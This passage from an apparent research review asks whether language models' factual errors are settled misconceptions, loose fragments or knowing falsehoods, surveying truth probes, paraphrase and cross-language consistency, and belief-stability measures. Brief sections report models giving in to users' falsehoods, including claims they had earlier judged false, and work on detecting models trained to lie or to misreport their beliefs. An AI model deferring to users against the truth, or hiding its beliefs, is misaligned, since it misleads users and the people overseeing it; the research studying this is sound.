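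A model can also rank an answer first without holding it true. In the Volvo example, the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first but gave it only a 0.465 probability of being correct. Gekhman and colleagues used one wording per question and did not check related facts, such as whether a model that ranks Paris first as the capital of France also places Paris in France. Their results therefore do not show that the models have beliefs in the operational sense.

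Ranking answers by asking the model whether each one was true always worked better than ranking them by the model's probability of writing them. This result fits the fragment view as well as the expression view, because a model with fragmented knowledge could recall a fact when asked one question but not another, without anything holding the truth back.

The study's facts are also obscure. Few people have an opinion about who made a particular bus, so a model that ranks Volvo above BMW cannot be ranking the truth above a popular belief.

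### What a probe might be measuring

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, doubt that truth probes measure belief. They tested the method of Burns and colleagues and an earlier probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, a small neural network trained on labelled statements. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, their short version of the paper, describes tests on Meta's LLaMA-30B model. Both methods failed to generalise in basic ways. For instance, probes trained on affirmative sentences did not work on sentences containing "not".

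Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that better engineering may not solve the problem. A probe learns whatever property best fits its training data, and many properties correlate with truth, such as being widely repeated. "Riga is in Latvia" is both true and widely repeated, so a probe for truth and a probe for widely repeated claims would give it the same score, and training on thousands of similar sentences would not favour one over the other. The two probes would differ on "red enrages bulls", which is false but widely repeated.

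This objection also applies to methods that use no labels. If most people accept a claim, most people reject its opposite, so common opinion also satisfies the consistency condition that Burns and colleagues used. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that their method first removes the difference between "Yes" and "No" and then relies on knowledge being the next most prominent difference, which is not guaranteed.

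A probe could also pick up plausibility. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, found directions that separate probable events, such as chilling a drink with ice, from improbable ones (snow), impossible ones (fire) and nonsensical ones (yesterday). In models with at least two billion parameters, these directions sorted sentences at least as well as their probabilities did, and they matched human judgements, including where people disagreed. Misconceptions are plausible to many people, so a probe that tracked this kind of plausibility would label some of the most common ones as true.

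A model might develop a truth direction without anyone training it to tell the truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a very small network on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. The network first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false, which helped it predict what came next. If large models learn the distinction this way, their treatment of a popular falsehood should depend on the surrounding text. They would group the claim about bulls with truths if it appeared in an otherwise accurate article, and with falsehoods if it appeared on a page of debunked myths.

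### Whether probes carry over to new topics and wordings

A probe that tracks truth should work on subjects outside its training data. Orgad and colleagues found that their probes often scored above chance on new tasks, but did little better than output probabilities alone. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that required similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that the truth directions for different kinds of task are at right angles, so a probe for one task would not work on another.

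Later work suggests that models have both general and specialised truth directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on all its subject areas together and extracted five directions that worked in every area. After removing these shared directions, it found others that worked well in one area but were close to chance elsewhere. The choice of layer also matters. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes from some early layers classified almost all affirmative sentences correctly but almost all negated ones incorrectly, while probes from the middle layers worked on both. Some of the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann describe may therefore depend on which layer is probed.

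Results conflict on the effect of rewording. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions, but the rewording only added openings such as "The answer is" and "Simply put". *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested larger changes to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular falsehoods. In five models trained to answer wrongly, a direction's score fell from almost perfect on the original questions to between 0.52 and 0.59 when the questions had different wording or sentence structure, or were translated into another language and back.

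That study tests the falsehoods most like those at issue, and its probes seem to have learned the questions rather than the truth. However, special training to answer wrongly may have produced a signal that ordinary models lack. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which studied four families of ordinary models, similarly concludes that the separation between true and false statements depends on how closely the wording resembles familiar text.

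*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari et al., 2026) attributes some of these failures to superficial cues. If a model's right answers tend to be shorter, for example, a probe can score well by measuring length. To prevent this, Bhandari and colleagues added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was correct. Right and wrong answers each appeared equally often with "True" and with "False", so the probe could not predict this from the answer or the added word alone.

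Probes trained this way on one set of trivia questions transferred to two other sets in all three small models tested, with AUCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on one set and 0.57 to 0.68 on the other. They did better than conventional probes in five of six comparisons, but the two kinds of probe read different tokens, so the new labels may not explain the whole improvement.

The balancing also blocks only cues that work alone. A probe that can combine cues could still learn that "True" usually fits a short answer and "False" a long one, or that "True" fits whatever people commonly say. Bhandari and colleagues' best results came from non-linear probes, which can combine cues this way.

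### True, false or neither

Most truth probes must classify every statement as true or false, even if the model has learned nothing about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, built a probe with a third option, "neither". They tested it on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about where cities are, what medicines treat and what words mean. For the third category, they wrote statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

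Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reject three assumptions behind earlier probes. The first is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single scale, so that less support for a claim always means more support for its opposite. The second is that the researcher's labels match what the model has learned. A researcher would label the claim that Bissau is in Congo false, for example, but the model may have learned nothing about Bissau. The third is that the truth signal is at the final token.

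Their method trains a separate linear probe for each label and lets it select the most informative tokens. It then converts the three adjusted scores z into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The sum runs over the three labels, indexed by k. A further step returns every label that the data cannot rule out at a chosen confidence level, so an uncertain case may keep two labels.

The two-way probes often confidently classified statements about invented things as true or false. The new probe avoided many of these mistakes and transferred better between subjects. Its directions for "true" and "false" were nearly independent, averaging 1.93 on a measure that would be close to 1 if both lay on a single line and 2 if they were fully independent. Pushing the activations along the new "true" direction changed the probability of the correct word relative to a random one nearly three times as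 much as pushing them along the direction that Marks and Tegmark's method finds.

A three-way probe could in principle help sort a model's errors. When a model states a falsehood, a reading of "true" may mean that the model has a settled false idea. A reading of "neither" would indicate a guess, as with the invented birthdays, and "false" would indicate that the model registered the statement as false but made it anyway. But the probe may have learned to recognise strange names rather than missing knowledge, since all its examples of "neither" contain invented words. The "true" and "false" labels also come from reference works, and the statements are simple facts on which reference works and common opinion rarely differ.

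### When common opinion is wrong

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes can detect errors that come from strong associations. For example, many texts mention Barack Obama together with Chicago. A model can use this link to say correctly that he studied there, or falsely that he was born there. When a model invents a birthplace for an unknown person, it has no such link to use.

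To separate the two kinds of error, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed a wrong answer as an associated error if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated error otherwise. Of 12,293 answers from Llama-3-8B, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors.

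A probe at the last token distinguished correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUC of 0.93, but from associated errors with an AUC of only 0.69. Using the answer's probability instead gave AUCs of 0.86 and 0.49, respectively. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned, regardless of whether it is true.

The sorting rule makes some of this similarity unavoidable, because it selects errors that depend on the name the way correct answers do. But associated errors also resembled correct answers in tests that the rule did not use, such as corrupting the activations for the name itself. An AUC of 0.69 is still above chance, so the activations contained some information about correctness that the answer's probability did not.

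Popular falsehoods probably resemble the associated errors more than the invented birthplaces, since many texts link "bull" with "red". Associated errors also made up 14% of answers about well-known subjects, compared with 1% for the least known. If the resemblance holds, the probes that detect guesses well would be least reliable on misconceptions. However, Cheang and colleagues tested facts about individual people and things, not popular myths.

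A probe's result on a popular falsehood is also more informative when the probe scores the claim as false. If it scores the claim about bulls as false, common opinion cannot explain the result, so the model may well register the truth, although the probe could instead be detecting that the sentence often appears in lists of myths. A score of true means either that the model has the misconception or that the probe is tracking common opinion.

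*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) offers some support for the view that a probe may be working properly when it labels a falsehood "true", because the model itself treats the falsehood as true. The paper trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to models' own answers. The probes' scores sometimes differed from the facts but helped predict whether a model would retract an answer, as one would expect if the probes measured what the model treats as true.

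Checking whether a model believes something other than what it says requires independent evidence of its beliefs, and even research on deliberate lying often lacks it. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that many models trained to lie could not be shown to believe the opposite of what they said. It therefore created 13 new models whose hidden beliefs appeared in their written reasoning and carried over to other tasks. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models only instructed to lie. A judge that read the models' reasoning reached 82% balanced accuracy, partly because the selection favoured models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

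## Whether an error survives a change of wording, language or pressure

The positions on model errors differ first over contextuality, the range of situations in which a speaker applies an idea. A model with a coherent misconception about bulls should say that red enrages them whether the question mentions a cape or a flag, and whether the user writes in English or Spanish. If the claim is only a fragment, some of these changes should change the answer. If the model has the correct information but states the falsehood anyway, its answer should often change with what the user seems to want, but rarely with neutral rewording.

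### Measuring consistency apart from accuracy

The usual method is to write several versions of a question, ask each one in a separate conversation, and calculate the share of pairs that get the same answer. The score doesn't depend on whether the answers are right, so a model that always makes the same mistake scores 1.

Suppose a model answers ten versions of a question and gets eight wrong. Six of the wrong answers are the same, and the other two differ from those six and from each other. The eight wrong answers make 28 pairs, of which 15 match, so the consistency of the error is 15/28, or about 0.54.

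The figure for all ten answers is lower. They make 45 pairs, and the two right answers add one match, for a total of 16, so consistency is 16/45, or about 0.36. A second model that gets eight versions right scores 28/45, or about 0.62, even though its two wrong answers differ. Overall consistency therefore depends heavily on accuracy. Only the figure for wrong answers directly measures whether errors are stable, and many studies do not report it.

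Even that figure means little until a researcher compares it with chance and with the agreement between answers to one repeated wording.

### Two early measures

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) introduced ParaRel, the best-known early test of this kind. It has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as where a person was born. "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on", for example, should both lead to the same television channel. They tested BERT and similar models, which fill in a missing word, and limited their choices to words that were correct for at least one item in the relation.

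BERT-large gave the right answer to 48.1% of the original patterns and the same answer to 61.1% of pairs of patterns. It was right on every pattern for only 29.5% of the facts. These figures cover both right and wrong answers, but Elazar and colleagues also looked separately at the facts that the model got wrong on every pattern. Among those facts, 48.1% of the pairs matched (the same number as the accuracy, by coincidence). Among facts it got right on at least one pattern, 65.2% matched. BERT-large's errors were thus less stable than its knowledge, but far from random.

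Some of that stability may have come from models favouring common answers. A program that always gives the most common answer for a relation, whoever the question is about, is perfectly consistent and was right 23.1% of the time. A model that tends to answer "London" when asked where anyone was born will repeat many of its errors without having learned anything false about those people.

Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency*, tested whether a model's background knowledge predicts its answer to a question, rather than whether the answer changes when the question is reworded. For example, a model that correctly answers whether trees grow on mountains and whether mountains can have tundra should be more likely to be right about whether peaks rise above the tree line.

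For each common-sense question, the researchers took related facts from a database and turned them into yes-or-no questions. They added matching questions whose answer was no, because some models said yes to nearly everything. A model that got three of four "yes" questions and two of four "no" questions right would have a background score of (0.75 + 0.5)/2 = 0.625. The researchers then predicted that the model would answer the common-sense question correctly if this score was above a threshold, and measured how good the predictions were at different thresholds.

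The resulting conceptual consistency was low but rose with model size, up to the largest model, which had 66 billion parameters. Part of the rise may reflect accuracy, because the researchers used average precision. On that metric, random guessing scores about as high as the share of questions the model gets right, so a more accurate model starts from a higher baseline. The measure also treats all wrong answers alike, so it can show that a model's ignorance extends across a topic, but not that its false answers fit together.

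### Rewording and stable errors in later models

Rewording a question still changes many answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on four sets of factual and mathematical questions. Accuracy changed only modestly between paraphrases, but individual answers often switched between right and wrong, with mismatch rates reaching over 23%. The models often got at least one paraphrase right, so Faghih and colleagues infer that the models have the knowledge but retrieve it unreliably. But luck can produce the same result, since a model that guesses at random among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts.

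*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models on average gave the same answer to all six versions of a multiple-choice question about 70% to 85% of the time. Like the mismatch rates, this figure covers right and wrong answers together. A model could fall within that range by always answering three quarters of the questions correctly and varying its answers to the rest, or by repeating most of its mistakes. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) focuses on questions that a model answers correctly as first worded but wrongly when paraphrased. These cases fit the fragment view well, but they cannot show how common fragments are, because the selection excludes any error that appears in every wording.

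Birth dates are a useful test because a wrong one has almost no consequences for other beliefs. In *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, Jacomy and Borra (2024) asked for the birth dates of 128 people in 32 wordings each, with randomness set as low as possible. The best model, GPT-4, had an average consistency of 70.5% over all answers, and 54.4% of its answers were right. When all 32 of its answers about a person agreed, the date was right 90.8% of the time, so about one in ten of these consistent dates was wrong. Falcon-7B, a much weaker model, gave perfectly consistent answers for 20 people, but only one of those dates was right.

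These wrong dates recur across a wide range of conditions but aren't connected to other claims in a structured way, so a consistency test can rule out a coherent misconception more easily than it can establish one.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, separated stable errors from unstable answers. They varied the prompt 10 to 50 times and calculated the probability that two randomly chosen versions got the same answer. A question counted as stable if this probability was at least 0.8, which requires at least 18 identical answers with 20 versions. Most errors on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular falsehoods, were stable. Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, produced many more unstable answers. The table gives average accuracy and the share of questions on which a model's answer changed at least once.

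| Model | TruthfulQA: right | TruthfulQA: answer changed | Med-HALT: right | Med-HALT: answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20% | 23% | 29% | 52% |
| Pythia-12B | 20% | 20% | 28% | 50% |
| OPT-30B | 23% | 23% | 28% | 50% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 22% | 35% | 61% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 39% | 17% | 35% | 31% |

The "changed" columns cover all answers, but they can be used to estimate the minimum share of wrong answers that stayed the same. Llama-3-8B-Instruct never changed its answer to about 83% of the TruthfulQA questions. Its average accuracy was 39%, so it was right every time on at most 39% of them. It therefore gave the same wrong answer every time to at least 43% of the questions, which accounts for more than two thirds of its errors.

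This evidence for settled misconceptions is weaker than it looks because the test was mild. For TruthfulQA, Ganesh and colleagues kept each question's wording and shuffled the six example questions and answers that came before it. For Med-HALT, they shuffled the answer options, so a model that favours a certain position or letter would change its answer for reasons unrelated to medicine. The contrast between the two benchmarks may therefore come partly from how the researchers varied the prompts. On a third benchmark, drawn from Wikipedia, they used paraphrases, and the models in the table changed their answers on roughly 40% to 50% of the questions. But nobody checked whether the automatic paraphrases kept the meaning of the original questions.

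The stable errors differ in kind. Llama-3-8B-Instruct always answered that Rosa Parks was the first person in the civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. Many people share this misconception, and they connect it with a larger story about how the bus boycott began. The model also always answered that a mouse should not have a cookie because it will ask for a glass of milk. This is the plot of a well-known picture book, and the question probably leads the model to reproduce it every time.

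Uncertainty-based tools for detecting hallucinations are likely to miss both. Across 16 models, the four tools that Ganesh and colleagues examined generally separated stable from unstable answers more clearly than right from wrong ones. When the researchers added a Wikipedia search, the models made fewer errors, but many stable errors became unstable because differently worded questions brought up different articles. A chatbot with web access may therefore change its answer for reasons unrelated to how its own knowledge is organised.

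### Changing the context and keeping the question

Paraphrasing a question always risks changing its meaning. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, avoid this by leaving the question unchanged and putting a neutral sentence on the same topic before it. For instance, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they add that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They call the stability of the answers cross-contextual consistency, or C3.

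Their starting point is that a model has no single coherent view. They describe it as a mixture of views, each with a probability. A view v marks every basic claim as true or false, and the support for a response g to a prompt f is

support = 1 − Σ P(v), summed over the views in which f is true and g is false

Suppose that views in which Sydney is the capital of Australia have a total probability of 0.3 and all the others make it Canberra. When a user asks for the capital, the support for "Sydney" is 0.3 and the support for "Canberra" is 0.7. Nobody can list a model's views, so Wu and colleagues treat each new context as a way of drawing one. They collect 30 answers to the plain question and 30 to versions with different added sentences, and calculate

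C3 = 1 − D(P, P′)

where P is the distribution of answers to the plain question, P′ is the distribution with the added sentences, and D is a distance between them scaled from 0 to 1.

The mixture resembles the compartments David Lewis described, with probabilities attached. But C3 examines one question at a time, so it cannot show that the answers within a view fit together, and a model made up of unrelated fragments could produce the same scores.

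Wu and colleagues tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025 on six benchmarks, and ten more models only on statistics questions. The table shows how well three kinds of stability separated right answers from wrong ones on five of the benchmarks. The numbers are AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Questions | Neutral sentence added (C3) | Same question repeated | Question paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
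| Arithmetic word problems | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Long factual answers | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Short questions on obscure facts | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Common sense | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| High school statistics | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

C3 covers all answers, but an AUC compares right answers with wrong ones, so these results are also evidence about errors. If most errors were settled misconceptions, they should be about as stable as right answers, and the AUC should be near 0.5. On obscure facts, wrong answers shifted much more than right ones, as guesses would. On statistics, right and wrong answers were hard to tell apart by their stability. Misconceptions are more plausible in statistics, where a few principles connect many answers, than in questions about record releases. But a low AUC could also mean that the right answers were unstable.

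Wu and colleagues also sorted the questions by accuracy and C3, averaged over the 16 models. They describe questions with low accuracy and high C3 as ones where models are "consistently trapped on incorrect answers", and found a notable cluster of them in statistics. They suggest shared misconceptions as a cause. But "low" means below the median, so half of the models may have answered such a question correctly every time.

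The added sentences seem to have been fairly neutral. On the statistics questions, they did not consistently raise or lower accuracy across 26 models, and another model assigned about 96% of the sentences to the intended subject. But C3 measures whether the distribution of answers changes, not whether the answers agree. A model that chose A half the time and B half the time, with or without the extra sentence, could get a perfect score. A high C3 can therefore count as evidence of a settled error only when read alongside the spread of the answers.

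### Asking in another language

Changing the language changes nearly all the words. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) applied ParaRel's method to models trained on several languages, with patterns such as "X was born in Y" and "X is originally from Y". To test for a misconception, a researcher would compare the wrong answers between languages and between wordings in one language. Without the second comparison, sensitivity to wording could look like a difference between languages.

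For example, many people in South Korea used to believe that sleeping in a closed room with an electric fan running can be fatal. A model might affirm this in Korean and deny it in English. Follow-up questions in Korean could help explain why. If the model also said that a fan uses up the oxygen in a room, and therefore recommended leaving a window open, it would have a connected set of false ideas that Korean prompts activate. If it answered these questions correctly, the claim would look more like an isolated sentence learned from Korean texts. The model might also be giving the answer it has learned Korean readers expect.

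Translation can create false disagreements, as the word *dynamis* may have done in the Greek study of children's ideas about force. A model could give different answers in two languages because the questions mean different things, or because it was trained on too little text in one language to do more than guess. Wrong answers that vary in one language but agree in the other would suggest such a gap in knowledge rather than two conflicting conceptions of the subject.

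### Repeating a falsehood to a model

Pressure from a user differs from a neutral change of context because it encourages agreement. Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested seven models with 100 false statements, from "A square has five sides" to obscure errors. According to ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026), the researchers repeated each statement up to 50 times in one conversation and kept the full exchange in the model's context.

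Claude 3.5 Sonnet affirmed the falsehood in 0.08% of turns and GPT-3.5 in 12.3%, with the other models in between. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 statements at first but affirmed 18 at the fiftieth repetition. These rates cover all replies and measure how often a model agreed with the user, not whether its wrong answers were consistent.

Some models went back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same statement, which the researchers call reverberation. A model with a firm belief should keep rejecting the statement, and one that had given in to the user should keep agreeing. Random variation between replies might explain the switching if the model was close to undecided.

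In a second test, the researchers argued for the falsehoods with growing force. DeepSeek-R1 affirmed them in 22.2% of turns, but that figure may include mockery misread as agreement. The model's replies were often sarcastic, and the people who classified them agreed with each other less than they did for any other model.

The experiment mostly tests whether a correct answer survives pressure, since the models nearly always rejected the falsehood at first. A test of whether an error survives would start with something the model already gets wrong. The Arizona team came closer to this by showing models their own earlier false answers in a new conversation. ScholarPeer reports that four of the models corrected every one, though the errors were few and their number varied between models. Those errors were evidently not firm, but asking a model to look again may itself suggest that something is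 wrong.

The university's announcement, University of Arizona News' *Study*, adds that all seven models deferred to users more often on obscure topics. How much they deferred apparently depended on what they knew, because models that agreed with whatever users said should have deferred equally on every topic. The seven models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones have replaced them.

### Telling fragments from deference

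A model can drop a right answer because its knowledge is fragmented or because it defers to the user. When a user repeats dozens of times that a square has five sides, the model might respond to the user's opinion, to the repeated pairing of "square" with "five sides", or to both.

A first step is to establish what a model says without pressure. In *The Earth is Flat because*, Xu, Lin and colleagues tried to persuade models of falsehoods only on questions the models could already answer correctly. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) compared answers to the same claim with and without pressure. In Stuff (2026), they describe having a model write true and false statements about a film or book, asking it to check them in a separate conversation, and then challenging it with its own false claims. The models sometimes accepted claims they had identified as false. RIT's *Research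 reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* reports that agreement with a false claim increased by 28 percent after a follow-up nudge.

This rules out simple ignorance in those cases, but the wording of the prompts may still have influenced the models. One prompt began "For me, I really love the scene where", which assumes that the scene exists. A model could continue from that assumption without any tendency to please the user. When models invented a reference to Hitler in a film, they often surrounded it with accurate history. The resulting false account was detailed and connected, but the models had previously rejected the scene or never mentioned it, so the connections arose during the conversation.

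It also matters whether the user gives reasons. *Truth Decay* (2025) describes two kinds of pressure. In one, the user states a wrong answer as fact. In the other, a second model argues for the wrong answer over several turns. Giving way to a bare assertion suggests deference more strongly than giving way to an argument, because a plausible but false argument might persuade the model.

Several comparisons could separate the two explanations more cleanly.

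| Comparison | If the answer depends on cues | If the model defers to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the question without expressing an opinion | The answer may change | The answer stays the same |
| Present a false claim as the user's belief, then as an anonymous sentence to check | Both versions have a similar effect | The user's belief has a much larger effect |
| Say "I think that's wrong" without offering another answer | The answer changes little, since no new facts or associations appear | The model often abandons its answer, right or wrong |
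| Start a new conversation with the original question | An error tied to the wording returns | An error that came from the user's opinion disappears |
| Replace fifty repetitions with fifty turns of neutral talk about squares | The answer may still drift | The answer stays the same |

The last comparison would help to interpret the Arizona results, because fifty repetitions also make the conversation much longer. It would also help to record when a model changes its answer. Two models can end with the same answer even if one changed immediately and the other at the fortieth repetition, but the first model's original answer probably had much weaker support. *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that gives particular weight to early stability and also reflects whether a model recovers after a change.

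Researchers can also run the same comparisons in reverse, starting with an error the model already makes and having the user insist on the truth. A deferential model should accept this correction and then accept a second, false one just as readily. If the model accepts only the true correction, the user has probably helped it retrieve something it had already learned. A model with a settled misconception should resist both corrections unless the user offers evidence.

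## Whether a model's answers follow from one underlying belief

A model can repeat a falsehood in every wording and still have learned nothing beyond the sentence itself. The positions on model errors therefore also differ over relational structure, meaning how ideas affect one another. A model with a coherent misconception that red provokes bulls should predict that a matador with a green cape will face fewer charges. If the model has only a fragment, its answer about the green cape could go either way, depending on which associations the question triggers. A model that encodes the truth but says something else might repeat the popular claim in conversation, then advise a farmer what to wear without relying on it.

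### Four standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling a representation inside a model a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to varying degrees.

Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about subjects the model ought to know. This is a criterion because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Accuracy is not enough, because a probe can score well by tracking something that merely correlates with truth. Azaria and Mitchell's probe was over 80% accurate on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the two philosophers added sentences containing "not".

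Coherence requires a model's beliefs to be consistent with each other. If a model strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France. The method used to measure these beliefs should also work on combined statements, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Coherence alone is too weak a test, since common opinion is also roughly coherent.

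Uniformity means that the model represents truth in the same way across subjects, such as cities and plants. Use means that the model relies on this representation to produce its output. Suppose a researcher alters the activations so that the model represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model then stops recommending an umbrella for a walk in the rain, it was using the representation.

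The accuracy criterion applies only to subjects on which the model should be right, so it does not rule out misconceptions about other subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein start with true beliefs for practical reasons and leave systematically false ones for later work. By their standards, a coherent misconception would be a representation that meets the other three criteria but is wrong about one subject.

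They also doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model, since a model has no body or clear preferences, and nobody can pay it to bet honestly. Later researchers have nevertheless given models decisions to make and checked whether those decisions match the models' statements.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single hidden number could account for a model's answers to many questions about the same case. They used three kinds of case, with 500 of each. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify secret werewolves, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read a description of a social science experiment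 and predicted which of two groups would have the higher average result.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model 16 questions about each case, in separate prompts. Three ask how likely the event is: one for a number, one for a range and one for a verbal rating such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 ask for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet.
2. Use most of the cases to estimate how each answer depends on a hidden number z between 0 and 1, which stands for the model's degree of belief.
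3. For each remaining case, infer z from only some of the answers, for example the three about likelihood.
4. Use that z to predict the other answers, and compare the predictions with what the model answered.

For a decision with two options, the formula is

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β logit(z)

Here a = 1 means the model takes the action, and logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Each question has its own α and β, and β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely.

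A bet that gains four points if the patient has kidney disease and loses one point otherwise breaks even when the probability of disease is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. In this example, β is 2 and α is 2.77. If z is 0.4, logit(z) is about −0.405, the right-hand side is 2.77 − 0.81 = 1.96, and the model accepts the bet about 88% of the time. If z is 0.1, the right-hand side is 2.77 − 4.39 = −1.62, and it accepts about 16% of the time. The model is equally likely to accept or decline when logit(z) = −α/β, which here gives z = 0.2, the break-even probability.

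The formula is deliberately simple, because a flexible enough formula could produce any pattern of answers from a single number. Smolin and Wilder also tried using two hidden numbers instead of one, and more flexible curves, but neither change improved the predictions.

The researchers tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. For the most capable models, the formula's predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. The most capable models also remained predictable when the researchers fitted the formula to two kinds of case and applied it to the third, or to two ways of describing a decision and applied it to another. For these models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other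 answers combined.

These results suggest that apparent contradictions are not always evidence of fragmented knowledge. Screening at a 20% risk, accepting the four-to-one bet, and treating a missed case as four times as bad as a needless test were equivalent decisions. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision about screening. Yet in each version, their willingness to act still rose with the same underlying probability. A model can therefore give answers that seem to conflict because it converts one degree of belief into actions inconsistently. These differences had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra.

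However, the study tested uncertain predictions and therefore does not directly test factual errors. A patient's profile does not settle the diagnosis, so an estimated risk of 30% is not a mistake merely because the patient turns out to be healthy. The prompt also supplied all the evidence about the case. A model could give 16 well-matched answers by working out the risk from the patient's age and medical history each time, without any stored belief about the patient.

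The 16 questions also all concern the same unknown, so they show whether a model uses one estimate across different tasks, but not whether believing one claim leads it to believe another. A model that had learned only the sentence about bulls could give it a high probability, accept the bets and recommend avoiding red, while its answer about green capes could be right or wrong for unrelated reasons.

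A further experiment tested whether the estimate reflects the model in general or one particular line of reasoning. For each of 30 cases of each kind, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote five separate pieces of reasoning, and the researchers collected five probability estimates after each piece. Typically, about half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had just written. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped predict answers that followed another, but usually less well. The estimates therefore depended partly on tendencies that persisted between runs and partly on the reasoning in each run.

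### When a model acts on more than it says

An earlier study, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), examined whether a model's stated probabilities include all the information it uses to decide. The test compares the stated probability with the patient's actual diagnosis. If a model gives each of two patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only one with it, and that patient is in fact more likely to have it, the decision must reflect information that the stated probability left out.

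All four models showed such a gap on all four diagnostic tasks. To measure its size, the researchers predicted the real diagnosis from the model's stated probability, then added the model's decision and checked how much the prediction improved. The error fell by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by about 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

The gaps would probably be larger if models generally registered one thing and reported another. But these were neutral medical questions, and the models had no evident reason to hide anything. Yamin and colleagues add that their tests could not detect deliberate misreporting by a model sophisticated enough to make its decisions match its false reports.

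They also checked whether the models' probabilities agreed with one another. Suppose a model puts the chance that a patient smokes at 30%, the risk of heart disease at 40% if the patient smokes, and the risk at 10% otherwise. Its estimate of the overall risk should be 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19, or 19%. The models' estimates usually broke this rule by much more than those of a simple statistical program trained on the correct probabilities. Models that did well on the tests of decisions did not necessarily do well on this one. So a belief can guide what a model does, and thus meet the use criterion, without fitting the model's other beliefs.

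### Whether a belief survives alongside others

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, looked directly at relations between different claims. They adapted an idea from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, who holds that a stable belief stays probable when one supposes anything else that one does not reject. Their measure, graded belief stability, is the share of such suppositions under which a belief P survives:

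γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

The statements x are all the other statements in the test that the model does not reject, including those it neither accepts nor rejects. Pr(P | x) is the support for P given x, and t is the threshold this support must exceed. Dies and colleagues used the three-way probe from *The Trilemma of Truth*, which sorts statements into true, false and neither. They set t to the lowest support among the statements the probe classed as true. To estimate Pr(P | x), they ran the model on a sentence of the form "Given x, P" and applied a probe to its activations.

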